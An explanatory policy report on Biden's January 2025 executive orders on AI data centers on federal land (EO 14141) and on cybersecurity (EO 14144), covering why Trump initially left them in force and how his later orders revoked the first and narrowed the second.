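# Biden's January 2025 orders on AI data centers and cybersecurity (EO 14141 and EO 14144) under Trump

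## Why did Trump's first-day revocations leave these two orders in force?

President Joe Biden issued Executive Orders 14141 and 14144 to federal agencies in January 2025, in the last week of his term. EO 14141 concerns data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) on federal land. EO 14144 concerns cybersecurity and has one section on AI. Donald Trump took office on January 20 and signed EO 14148 that day, revoking 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Neither EO 14141 nor EO 14144 was on the list, so both stayed in force. Trump amended EO 14144 in June 2025 and revoked EO 14141 in July.

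A day later, Trump told a reporter who asked about EO 14141 that he liked the idea, which partly explains why he left it in force. The White House gave no reason in its rescission documents for keeping EO 14144.

### How a president cancels an earlier order

An executive order (EO) is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. The Constitution does not define such orders, but they have the force of law if the president bases them on proper authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Presidents can issue these orders, and their successors can undo them, without a vote of Congress. A successor can revoke an order, which cancels it, or amend it, which changes parts of the text. A newer order can also supersede an older one, overriding its instructions without removing the old text. Congress can nullify an order that rests on power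 it delegated to the president, according to a shorter Congressional Research Service introduction to the subject.

Section 9 of EO 14144, for example, amended a 2015 order on sanctions against foreign hackers. It replaced the order's opening subsection and left the rest in force.

The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion for the president's counsel, concludes that executive orders and other presidential directives stay in effect when the administration changes, until a president acts again, unless the document itself provides otherwise. It also concludes that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever the document is called. The Congressional Research Service quotes a counselor to President George W. Bush who made a similar point in 2008, describing Bush's order on budget earmarks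 as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with."

EO 14141 and EO 14144 would stay in force unless Trump revoked them, so their absence from the list is weak evidence that he approved of them. He may have wanted to keep them, or his staff may not have made up their minds.

### The two orders and the agencies behind them

Biden signed EO 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on January 14, 2025. The order required the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier" AI data centers, which can develop AI models that roughly match or surpass the state of the art. It also required the Department of the Interior to find land for clean power plants to supply the data centers.

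Biden signed EO 14144, the White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), on January 16, two days after EO 14141. He wanted to make companies that sell software to the government prove that they develop it securely, to strengthen federal agencies' networks and encryption, and to use AI in cyber defense.

Most of the work under EO 14144 falls to three bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies defend their networks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turns guidance into requirements for agencies. In EO 14141, Biden also directed NIST's AI Safety Institute to write security guidelines for frontier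 AI and evaluate models developed on the federal sites.

### What was on the list

Trump's first-day revocations are listed in EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The list has 78 entries, made up of 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and many of the entries match those complaints.

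Trump's first-day revocations included Biden's main order on AI, EO 14110 of October 30, 2023. According to the Conference Board, a business research group, that order set general principles for governing AI, provided for developers to share safety information with the government, directed agencies to study risks, and included protections for workers and consumers. Developers whose systems posed risks to national security, the economy or public health had to share the results of their safety tests, E&E News (2025) reported. The revocation was expected, because Republicans had attacked the order around the time of their July 2024 convention, claiming that it "hinders AI innovation", as Just Security recounts. They could not have promised then to revoke EO 14141 or EO 14144, which Biden did not issue until January 2025.

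Trump's staff had evidently gone through Biden's actions from the days he signed EO 14141 and EO 14144, so timing can't explain why the two orders were left off the revocation list. Seventeen of the list's 78 entries date from January 2025. Most of the seventeen are housekeeping, such as lines of succession inside departments. Two are memoranda on Cuba policy from January 14, the day Biden signed EO 14141. The last entry is EO 14143, on appointing former AmeriCorps volunteers to civil service jobs, which Biden signed on January 16, the same day as EO 14144.

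The staff may have known of the two orders but not finished judging them, and the dates don't rule this out. An order on AmeriCorps alumni takes little study, but EO 14141 fills about twenty pages of the Federal Register, and much of EO 14144 is highly technical.

EO 14141 looked like a natural target for revocation, so its subject doesn't explain why it stayed in force either. On the day Biden signed it, Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) noted that the order mentions "clean power" a dozen times and fits with the climate measures Trump had said he would revoke. EO 14148 revoked several of those measures, including Biden's 2021 orders on the climate crisis and on clean energy in federal operations, but not EO 14141.

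### What Trump and others said about EO 14141

The best evidence of Trump's view comes from January 21, his second day in office. He was at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centers. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's order opening federal land to data centers. Trump first asked which centers the reporter meant. When the reporter repeated the question, he answered, "No, I wouldn't do that," and added that it sounded like something he would like. He said he wanted federal land opened for data centers because he thought they were going to be very important.

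Trump's answer to a reporter the day after he signed EO 14148 shows that he favored building data centers on federal land, but not that he or his staff had spared EO 14141 on purpose. In the transcript, he seems to be reacting to the reporter's description of the order, which mentioned the land and the energy production but left out the conditions that Biden had attached for companies. Press coverage nonetheless presented the order's survival as a decision. For NPR, Shivaram (2025) described the order as the one Biden AI measure that Trump wanted to keep.

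Government Technology's *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (2025) reports that Joseph Majkut, an energy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expected Trump to relax the clean-energy requirements in EO 14141 even if he kept the order. Trump had told a rally the weekend before that he would cut environmental regulations.

On January 16, before Trump took office, Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans thought the AI data center order aligned with some of their goals, since they also wanted faster energy permits and more data centers. This makes it more plausible that Trump left the order in force deliberately, but doesn't prove it.

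After the first-day revocations, Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration should consider Biden's data center order thoroughly before cutting it. His main reason was that the order tied new data centers to new power plants. If companies build large centers without adding generating capacity, households end up competing with them for a limited supply of electricity. LaRivee also saw a resemblance to Trump's own 2019 AI order, which had called for partnerships with industry and wider access to computing power. He thought geothermal energy might save Biden's order, since Biden had told the Interior Department to designate at least five priority zones for it and Chris Wright, Trump's nominee for energy secretary, had called it a promising resource.

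LaRivee said Trump might trim the parts on AI safety and clean energy, and warned that surviving the first day did not guarantee that the order would last. Trump revoked all of EO 14141 in July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) blamed the order's DEI and climate requirements, which were already in it when he left it in force in January.

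### The missing explanation for EO 14144

Trump gave no reason in EO 14148 for leaving the cybersecurity order in force. He did not mention the order in his second round of revocations in March, and the White House did not mention it in the accompanying fact sheet, so any explanation has to be inferred from the text.

EO 14144 contains nothing about climate or diversity programs. In its first section, Biden called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, a view Trump's advisers were unlikely to reject. The order also rewrote the grounds for sanctions against foreign hackers, so revoking it whole would have made it unclear which wording applied. Trump's later decision to amend the order rather than revoke it, in EO 14306 of June 6 (White House, 2025), is consistent with these reasons for keeping it. But a decision made in June is weak evidence of what the new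 White House thought in January, and quite possibly nobody there had yet formed a view.

### What survival was worth

Because the orders stayed in force, Trump's appointees inherited the deadlines in them. The Departments of Defense and Energy had until February 28 to identify their sites. OMB had 30 days from January 16 to recommend contract language on secure software. Companies and advocacy groups could not sue to enforce the cybersecurity deadlines, because EO 14144 includes the usual clause saying it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so in practice only the president could insist that agencies meet them.

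EO 14141 had a further weakness. Biden had built it partly on other documents of his, and Trump had begun to remove them.

EO 14141 mentions EO 14110 twice. One mention is a passing remark about competition and has no practical effect. The other concerns the security standards that Biden wanted every lease to require for the site and the AI models on it. He told NIST to choose standards that drew on the guidelines it had written under EO 14110 and an older cybersecurity order, EO 14028 of 2021. Revoking EO 14110 did not erase those guidelines. Agencies had already finished much of the work the order called for, as The Conference Board observed, and the AI Safety Institute had a separate legal foundation, although its future was unclear. But in EO 14148 Trump also told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend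 it as appropriate. An official drafting a lease in February 2025 would therefore have been pointing companies to guidelines that the White House might soon withdraw.

EO 14141 relies more heavily on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), Biden's October 2024 directive on AI in defense and intelligence. Companies on federal sites were to help advance the memorandum's objectives and offer the government access to their models on terms consistent with it. EO 14148 did not revoke NSM-25, but it put all of Biden's national security memoranda under review and gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which ones Trump should rescind.

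EO 14144 was less exposed to the revocations than EO 14141. Biden presented it as a continuation of EO 14028, which Trump had also left in place, and it never cites EO 14110. It does refer to two national security memoranda that fell under the same review, one of them on preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. But EO 14144 itself sets the agencies' encryption deadlines, so they would have stayed in force even if that memorandum had been revoked.

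In EO 14148, Trump also gave his domestic and economic policy directors 45 days, until March 6, to send him a further list of Biden's orders to rescind. The result was EO 14236 of March 14, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It has 18 entries, although the fact sheet issued with it, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Rescinds Additional Harmful Biden Executive Actions* (2025), gives the number as 19. EO 14236 again left both EO 14141 and EO 14144 in force. It also left NSM-25 in force, but rescinded two other national security memoranda, on the foreign policy workforce and on arms transfers.

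The March list also revoked EO 14126, a September 2024 order on labor standards that EO 14141 used to define one of its criteria for choosing among companies that wanted to build on federal land. Officials could still have applied the criterion, because EO 14141 lists the main practices it covers: prevailing wages, registered apprentices, and a collective bargaining agreement reached before hiring starts. But they would have been rewarding companies for the kind of policy that the White House had just denounced as "radical" and "union-driven".

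In the same fact sheet, the White House said Trump would continue to review and repeal Biden's policies. His administration was already preparing a replacement for Biden's AI policy. On January 23 Trump had signed a new AI order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, according to GovCIO Media's *Trump Signs AI EO to Reorient Federal Tech Approach* (2025). The plan was due by July 22, and Trump revoked EO 14141 that same month.

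## What did EO 14141 demand of companies building on federal land, and what replaced it?

Biden's EO 14141 let AI companies lease federal land for very large data centers and get their permits quickly. In return, they had to supply their own clean power, pay all the costs, protect their AI models from theft and let the government test the models. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through EO 14318. He kept offering federal land and fast permits but dropped those conditions.

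Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the Biden White House, said leading developers would want data centers of up to five gigawatts by around 2028 (Parvini, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*, 2025). That is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Chhabra wanted the centers in the United States to keep adversaries from accessing the models and to avoid depending on other countries for AI.

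### From bare land to full operation in three years

Section 4 of the White House order is mostly a schedule.

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy | Each identify at least three sites |
| March 15, 2025 | Interior | Identify land for clean power plants and designate at least five geothermal zones |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy | Invite companies to bid |
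| June 30, 2025 | Defense and Energy | Announce the winners and settle how they can apply for leases |
| End of 2025 | Permitting agencies | Issue all permits needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Companies | Start building |
| December 31, 2027 | Companies | Run the data centers at full capacity |

The dates up to June 2025 were instructions to agencies, although Biden added "if possible" to the instructions to find sites and geothermal zones (areas with underground heat that power plants can tap). The later dates were goals. Permits could come after 2025 if the law required more time, and the construction and opening dates were targets for the leases.

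Biden asked the departments to favor land close to high-voltage lines, in places with clean air and near communities that wanted a data center. He also asked them to look for planned power plants nearby that had permission to connect to the grid but no buyer for their electricity. The Interior Department's land was meant to have room for enough clean power plants to match the data centers' electricity needs.

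Once bidding opened, companies would have at most 30 days to pick a site and submit plans for financing, construction, AI training, security and decommissioning. Winners could then apply for permits and a lease, and would own what they built. The departments were to choose at least one joint bid from small or medium-sized firms, if they received a qualified one.

The winners would then have six months to get their permits. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of major actions, and these reviews can take far longer. Biden therefore told the Defense Department to review the effects of AI data centers in general while bidding was open, so that the review of each site could build on it. He also asked agencies to find or create categorical exclusions, which are classes of actions that normally need no detailed NEPA review. Just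 Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* objected that this schedule put winning the AI race ahead of careful scrutiny.

Officials would judge the bids on sixteen criteria, including funding, experience, labor standards, energy and water efficiency, and the likely effect on other customers' power bills. A company with a weak labor plan could therefore still have won on its other strengths. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the order, wrongly lists labor standards among the obligations in the lease.

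### What the leases would require

Biden listed ten terms for the Departments of Defense and Energy to write into the leases, including target dates for construction and opening.

EO 14141 would have required a company to secure enough new clean generation to meet its data center's planned electricity needs hour by hour, from plants able to deliver power to the site. Nuclear, geothermal, solar, wind and water power counted as clean. So did coal or gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide over a year and stored it permanently. Companies would also have had to explore options such as geothermal power and long-duration storage, but not buy them.

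Under EO 14141, a company building on federal land would pay all the costs of its project, including new transmission lines, the government's environmental reviews, decommissioning and rent at fair market value. It would also pay for costs the project caused for grid operators and others outside the contract.

**Security.** The company would follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards chosen by NIST. These would protect model weights, the numbers that determine an AI model's outputs, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. The company would also report who had invested in the project and limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary considered a national security risk.

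**Government testing and use.** Each company that owned or ran a frontier data center on the land would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the models there for national security and other significant risks. The company would also commit to offering the government those models for national security work at market rates or better.

Under EO 14141, a company building on federal land would have to plan to offer startups any computing power it did not need for frontier training or other commitments. It would also have to buy an "appropriate share" of its most advanced chips from American factories, or draw up a plan to make American-made chips usable in its data centers.

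The two secretaries had some discretion over these terms. Biden told them to require the terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where doing so served national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought hourly matching would delay a data center the military needed could have argued for leaving it out. Trump's appointees could probably have loosened the leases considerably without amending the order.

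### Why hourly matching is hard

Hourly matching means buying clean power generated in the same hours the data center uses electricity. Under the looser annual method, a company only has to buy enough clean power to equal the data center's total electricity use over a year.

Take a hypothetical data center that draws a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW). It uses 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Its owner buys the output of 4,000 MW of new solar panels with a capacity factor of 25%, which means that on average they produce a quarter of their maximum. The panels generate:

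4,000 MW × 0.25 × 24 hours = 24,000 MWh a day

The daily totals match, so the owner would pass an annual test. But around noon the panels produce far more than the data center can use, and at night they produce nothing while the data center still uses 1,000 MWh every hour. Over 12 hours of darkness, the owner needs 12,000 MWh from batteries or another clean source. The owner would also need extra panels, because batteries lose some of the energy they store and some days are cloudy.

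A nuclear plant can supply power through the night without batteries, but new reactors take years to build. In the order, Biden also asked for a list of sites where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, eight years after the data centers on federal land were supposed to be running. Companies opening data centers in 2027 would have depended largely on solar or wind with storage, geothermal power, or plants that someone else had already planned.

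Biden insisted on new power plants because a data center that buys electricity from an existing solar farm takes it away from other customers. A coal or gas plant may then have to run more to supply them.

### What Trump put in its place

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is about three pages long in the Federal Register, far shorter than Biden's. Section 4 revokes EO 14141 in one sentence, without explanation.

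In its fact sheet on the new order, the White House complained about climate requirements and DEI in EO 14141. The climate complaint is fair, since Biden asked for clean power throughout the order. The DEI complaint is harder to justify. The words "diversity", "equity" and "inclusion" all appear in the order, but in passages about geology, legal claims and terrain. The White House may have meant the labor criterion, the help for small firms or the consultation with Native American tribes, but it did not say.

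EO 14318 offers federal help to any "Qualifying Project". A data center or supporting project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Trump defined a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, so every such project passes the load test. The other tests matter mainly for supporting projects, such as power plants, pipelines and chip factories. Trump named gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the things these projects could build or supply, but not wind or solar, although the list is open-ended. He also dropped Biden's focus on frontier AI, so a data center that only runs existing models can qualify.

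Trump told the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. He set no amount. Biden had only asked agencies to check whether their existing loan programs could help projects on federal land.

Trump also tried to stop this money from triggering environmental reviews. Federal funding does not count as a major action under NEPA if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. Trump told agencies to presume that they lack such control when they provide less than half of a project's cost. For a $2 billion project, an agency would presume that a federal loan of $800 million needs no NEPA review. If the loan were $1.2 billion, the agency would have to examine how much control it had.

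The clause covers only the funding, so a project on federal land may still need a review of its lease, which is a separate federal decision. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, described the clause more broadly, as a general exemption for projects with less than 50% federal funding.

Much of the rest of EO 14318 extends tools that Biden also used. Both presidents used categorical exclusions and FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits and publishes their schedules. Both asked the Army Corps of Engineers whether its standard nationwide permits for work in rivers and wetlands could cover data centers. But Biden aimed most of his permitting measures at federal sites, while Trump's also help projects on private land. Trump went further by telling the Environmental Protection Agency to change its air, water and waste rules to speed up Qualifying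 Projects. Agencies have since adopted many more exclusions. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 since Trump returned to office, for projects of all kinds.

Trump told the Interior and Energy Departments to authorize projects on federal sites they identify, after consulting industry. The defense secretary may lease land on military bases when he considers it "necessary or desirable". Trump set no minimum number of sites and no deadline for offering them. He imposed none of Biden's lease terms, but departments can write their own conditions into leases.

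| | EO 14141 (Biden) | EO 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | At least three sites each from Defense and Energy, by a fixed date; Interior land for power plants | Sites from Interior, Energy and Defense, with no minimum or deadline |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power rule; help for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal projects |
| Costs | Company pays all costs | No rule on who pays; possible federal loans, grants and tax incentives |
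| Labor | One of sixteen criteria for choosing winners | No provision |
| Security | Standards covering model weights; reporting of investors | No standards for companies; military bases must consider their own security |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No provision |
| Permitting | Goal of all construction permits by the end of 2025, for federal sites | Faster permits on federal and private land; NEPA presumption for funding below 50% |

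Model testing continued without the leases, through voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*.

### Would the conditions have slowed construction?

In *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, Patrick Hedger, policy director of the technology trade group NetChoice, welcomed the federal land and the faster permits. But he expected the rules on labor, materials and energy to delay projects and put off investors, and he compared the order to Biden's slow programs for electric vehicle chargers and rural broadband. Just Security was more sympathetic to Biden's aims but also worried that large companies could afford to meet such demanding criteria more easily than small ones, and that some investors might stay away.

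Both wrote in the days around the order's release, before any agency could have drafted a lease, and neither estimated how long the delay would be. Hedger's point about energy is the most convincing, because few sources could meet an hourly test by 2027. His point about labor is weaker, because the labor standards were not a condition of the lease.

The conditions also applied only to companies that chose federal land. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the vast majority of data center projects are on private land. A company that disliked Biden's terms could have built on private land instead, so the likelier danger was that no company would want the federal sites. The order could also do little for people living near data centers on private land.

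### Did they protect the country and its electricity customers?

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that wants the government to make building easier, argued for security conditions in a March 2025 submission to the Trump administration. AI developers are racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on keeping out Chinese state hackers may fall behind one that doesn't. If the government offers land, permits and financing in return for strong security, the spending makes business sense. The institute proposed offering these terms in special zones for data center clusters of at least five gigawatts. It also warned that existing federal standards would not be enough against the most capable attackers, which suggests that Biden's security condition would have been only a start.

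The institute favored a broad mix of energy sources and did not ask for an hourly clean-power rule. Trump could likewise have kept the security requirements and dropped the clean-power rule. The fact sheet contains no explanation for abandoning the security requirements.

The arguments about electricity bills came mostly from consumer and environmental groups. In Environment America's *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025), Abe Scarr of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, argued that data center developers should not be able to pass on the cost of grid upgrades to other customers. He hoped Trump would keep the protections.

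A data center can raise other people's electricity bills if the utility spreads the cost of new lines and equipment across all its customers, or if the extra demand pushes up the price of power. Biden's cost term addressed the first problem, and his requirement for new power plants addressed the second. Just Security complained that the order had few concrete mechanisms for holding down local costs. That is true of its general instruction to keep prices low, but the lease terms were fairly concrete for the sites they covered.

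Some environmentalists objected to the order despite its protections. Karen Orenstein of Friends of the Earth called it unwise to fast-track data centers on federal land at all. J. Alan Roberson, who heads an association of state drinking water officials, told Parvini that Biden should have had agencies collect figures on data centers' water use. Biden had partly done so by giving the Energy Department 60 days to publish draft reporting requirements that included water.

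When Trump announced his own policy in July 2025, Laurie Williams of the Sierra Club predicted higher power bills for hundreds of millions of people (*Energy Costs Could Skyrocket With Latest Trump Admin Decisions*, 2025). By the following March, Trump had adopted part of Biden's cost principle. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* announced that seven technology companies had promised to provide the new power their data centers need and to pay for grid upgrades. By July 2026, 23 governors and 187 utilities and data center developers had also signed (Tom's Hardware, *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*). The pledge is voluntary, and the new power does not have to be clean.

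Congress then put the principle into law with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The act directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat and one of the four senators who introduced it, had praised EO 14141 in January 2025 but doubted that Trump would carry it out. The office of another sponsor, Martin Heinrich, cited an estimate that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy. Liu and colleagues caution that the details of the cost rules are still unclear.

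## What did EO 14144 order on AI and software security, and what did the June 2025 order change?

Trump's June 2025 order, EO 14306, cut most of EO 14144's AI section and all of its new checks on software companies, but kept much of its work on federal networks. Under the two AI duties that remain, agencies must share existing research data and handle security flaws in AI systems as they do other flaws.

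*Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Biden, 2025) put federal spending on information technology at $100 billion a year. Biden wanted to use that spending to push companies to make safer software for all their customers. EO 14144 also covered logins, email, internet routing, cloud services and civil spacecraft. It gave CISA more access to civilian agencies' networks to hunt for intruders, encouraged digital identity documents to reduce benefit fraud, and sped up the move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), encryption designed to withstand a large quantum computer.

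### The AI section, item by item

Section 6 of EO 14144 contained five instructions on AI. Biden introduced them by saying AI could transform cyber defense by finding vulnerabilities quickly, detecting threats on a larger scale and automating the response. In June 2025, Trump kept that sentence almost unchanged but cut the next one, in which Biden said the government must accelerate the development and deployment of AI.

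EO 14144 directed the Energy Department to start a pilot program on using AI to defend energy infrastructure, working with the Department of Homeland Security and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The pilot was to start within 180 days of the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It could cover finding flaws, installing patches automatically and spotting unusual activity, both in office computers and in the systems that control physical equipment. Trump's June 2025 order removed the pilot.

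Biden gave the secretary of defense 270 days, until October 13, 2025, to set up a program that used advanced AI models for cyber defense. The one-sentence instruction included no budget and didn't describe what the models should do. Trump also removed the instruction.

**Datasets.** Researchers who train AI to recognize attacks need large collections of labeled examples, such as network records with the malicious traffic marked. Biden told NIST, the Energy Department, Homeland Security's science office and the National Science Foundation to prioritize funding for programs that encourage such collections. He also told them to open existing datasets to academic researchers as far as business confidentiality and national security allowed. Trump's June 2025 order removed the funding instruction but kept the one on access for researchers.

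**Research.** The same four bodies were to give priority to research on four topics:

- how people and AI can work together to analyze attacks
- the security of AI coding tools and the code they generate
- how to design secure AI systems
- how to prevent, respond to and recover from cyber incidents involving AI systems

Trump removed the whole list.

In EO 14144, Biden told the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence to handle AI vulnerabilities through the processes they already used for other software. This included tracking and reporting incidents involving AI, and sharing the technical traces that show an attacker has broken in. In June 2025, Trump kept this instruction and added the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity to the officials who coordinate it.

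EO 14144 gave agencies 150 days, until June 15, 2025, to carry out its instructions on datasets, research and AI flaws. Trump signed his amendment nine days before that deadline. EO 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), gives agencies until November 1, 2025, to carry out the two instructions that remain.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the amendment says the administration is refocusing AI work on "identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship." But Biden's AI section did not address speech or online content. CyberScoop's *Trump cyber executive order takes aim at prior orders, secure software, identity* (2025) suggests the remark may refer to a report by congressional Republicans, who accused the Biden administration of using AI to promote censorship. The stated focus on vulnerabilities also fits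 poorly with Trump's removal of the energy pilot, which could have used AI to find them.

Other explanations are more plausible. The law firm Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* suggests that the administration may have been clearing out Biden's policies before publishing its own AI action plan. Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber policy official in the Biden White House, noted that cutting research matched Trump's budget request (Leiserson (2025), in *Rapid Reaction*). That would explain the changes to the research list and the dataset funding better than it would explain the change to the Defense Department program, which was about using AI rather than studying it.

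Trump did not forbid any of this work. The Defense Department could still use AI models for cyber defense, but it no longer had a presidential deadline for doing so. Trump issued a new order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists among his cyber measures.

### What happened to the rest of the order

Outside the AI section, Trump tended to keep instructions about agencies' own networks and remove those that put new demands on contractors, with exceptions both ways.

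| Subject | What Biden ordered | After EO 14306 |
|---|---|---|
| Software attestations | Vendors send them to CISA, which checks them | Removed |
| Secure software guidance | NIST updates its guidance; OMB makes parts of it binding | NIST's work kept, with new deadlines; OMB's step removed |
| Minimum security practices | NIST identifies them; contractors must follow them | Removed |
| Digital identity | Agencies encouraged to accept digital documents for public benefits | Removed |
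| PQC | A list of available products, plus duties to buy and use them | List kept; other duties removed |
| Web encryption | Agencies support TLS 1.3 by January 2, 2030 | Kept |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Label required on consumer devices sold to agencies by January 4, 2027 | Kept |
| Threat hunting | CISA gets access to agencies' security data | Kept and slightly widened |
| Logins | Agencies try out phishing-resistant methods | Removed |
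| Internet routing | Agencies protect their addresses; NIST updates its advice | Agencies' duties kept; NIST's removed |
| Email | Encryption between users and servers, and between servers | Only encryption between users and servers kept |
| Cyber sanctions | Available against "any person" | Foreign persons only |

The guidance in the second row is mainly the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's set of practices for writing and delivering secure software. NIST had until December 1, 2025, to publish a preliminary update and another 120 days to finish it. Biden had then wanted OMB to make selected practices mandatory for software that agencies buy. Without that step, companies can choose whether to follow the update.

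Biden had also told NIST to identify minimum security practices from those already common across industry. Contractors would have had to follow them in their government work. The requirement would have reached well beyond software companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, counted it among the order's most ambitious.

The Cyber Trust Mark is a label for internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors, that meet security standards. Trump kept the requirement that device makers earn the label to sell to agencies, although he has generally retreated from using federal purchasing to improve security.

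#### Post-quantum cryptography

Biden's order had four main instructions on PQC. CISA was to list the kinds of products in which PQC was widely available. Within 90 days of a listing, agencies were to start asking for PQC when they bought such products. Agencies were also to turn on quantum-resistant key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, as soon as their existing equipment supported it. The State and Commerce Departments were to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms.

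Of these requirements, Trump's June 2025 order kept only the list, with a new deadline of December 1, 2025. It also kept the 2030 deadline for TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS 1.3 makes it easier to add quantum-resistant encryption, but an agency can use TLS 1.3 without it.

Leiserson thought the cuts mattered little, because the duties on purchasing and foreign outreach were fairly soft. The instruction on key establishment was more important. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a powerful quantum computer exists, so every year of delay exposes more messages. Biden had told agencies to switch to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) for key establishment but had set no date. A year later Trump himself ordered a faster transition to PQC, according to *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation* (Egan, Leiter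 and colleagues, 2026).

#### Digital identity and sanctions

The digital identity section was the only one Trump removed without a replacement. It had encouraged agencies to consider accepting documents such as state-issued mobile driver's licenses as proof of identity. The White House said it contained a "mandate for U.S. government issued digital IDs for illegal aliens," but the section had no such mandate and never mentioned immigrants. Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition told CyberScoop that the order did not require the government to issue digital IDs to anybody. Leiserson also rejected the White House's description, but considered the section too weak to have changed much.

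The White House's account of the sanctions change is also partly wrong. Trump replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in two places in the 2015 sanctions order, which the White House said would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) found no case in which the government had used these sanctions against a domestic person. The White House also said the change clarified that sanctions "do not apply to election-related activities." But Trump left in place the clause that allows sanctions for tampering with information to interfere in elections, so a foreign hacker who does that can still face them.

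### Did Trump hand the work to others or drop it?

The White House accused Biden of "micromanaging" technical decisions that departments and agencies could make better because they know their own budgets. The Congressional Research Service described a broader retreat from earlier administrations' efforts to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level, with Trump moving duties to industry or removing them.

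Leiserson saw more continuity. He thought most of Biden's approach was still intact, although with fewer specific instructions from the White House.

Each account fits part of the order. Agencies can still choose phishing-resistant logins, so Trump left that decision to them. Software companies can follow NIST's guidance voluntarily. But an agency can't easily replace a minimum standard for all federal contractors, and Trump asked nobody else to write one.

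Agencies would also probably get less help with the decisions Trump left to them. The administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget by 17%, according to Kim and Rubin of the law firm Latham & Watkins, and NIST's by 22%, according to Leiserson.

### The fight over software attestations

A software attestation is a supplier's formal statement to the government that it follows secure development practices. Biden introduced the requirement for these statements in 2021 through EO 14028, and OMB put it into effect in 2022 through memorandum M-22-18. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, agencies had to collect attestation forms, but no federal purchasing rule required companies to provide them. CISA published the form but had no official role in checking the answers. In EO 14144, Biden said that some companies promised to follow good practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed.

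He therefore ordered a central system of checks:

1. OMB would propose contract language, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would consider adopting it.
2. Companies would send CISA an attestation that computers could read, evidence to support it and a list of their civilian agency customers.
3. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and test a sample against the evidence.
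4. If the evidence fell short, CISA would tell the company and the agency, and the company could respond.
5. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, would publish the test results by company and software version. The director could also refer failures to the attorney general.

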